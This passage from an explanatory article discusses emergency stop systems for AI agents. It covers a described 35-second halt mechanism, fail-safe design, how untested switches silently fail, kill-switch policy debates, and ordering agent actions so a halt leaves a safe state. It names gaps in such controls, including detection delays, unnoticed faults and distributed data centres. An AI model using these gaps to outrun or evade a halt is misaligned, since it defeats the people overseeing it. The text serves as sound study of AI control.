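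OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system that carries out a halt, which covers every job in the company's research infrastructure in which a model produces output. The system stops that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. At Mythos 5's pace, an agent would take at most about two actions in that time. The 35 seconds do not include the time taken to notice the problem or decide what to do. With the delays of 20 September, an agent would still have had more than 15 minutes, enough for about 14 to 49 actions.

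Control Room also stops model output if Control Room itself fails. Many industrial valves work the same way, with a spring that closes them when the power goes out. The drawback is that a fault in the stop system interrupts research even when no agent has done anything wrong.

A stop mechanism can break without anybody noticing, because staff rarely use it. Suppose it breaks about once in ten years and staff test it once a year. A fault then lasts six months on average before a test reveals it, so the mechanism is out of order about 5% of the time. Monthly tests would reduce this to about 0.4%. In his order of 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom told California officials to advance a "kill switch" for the most advanced models and asked them to check regularly that it works.

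US politicians disagree about who should control such a switch. As Stan reports, one bill in Congress would let the Homeland Security secretary order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system, while another would leave the switch with the companies. Some experts doubt that a switch would be enough. Large models run in many data centres, which companies design to keep working when one part fails, and a developer may not control all of them.

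An outside halt doesn't require the agent to recognise a problem, and the agent's own reasoning can't prevent it. But it can come at a bad moment. If somebody halts the travel agent just after it has cancelled the old flight, the user is stranded, even though the halt worked as intended. Stopping a training run mostly wastes computing time, but for agents that handle bookings, payments or machinery, designers have to work out what state each halt would leave behind. An agent that books the new seat before it cancels the old one leaves the user with at least one flight whenever the halt comes.
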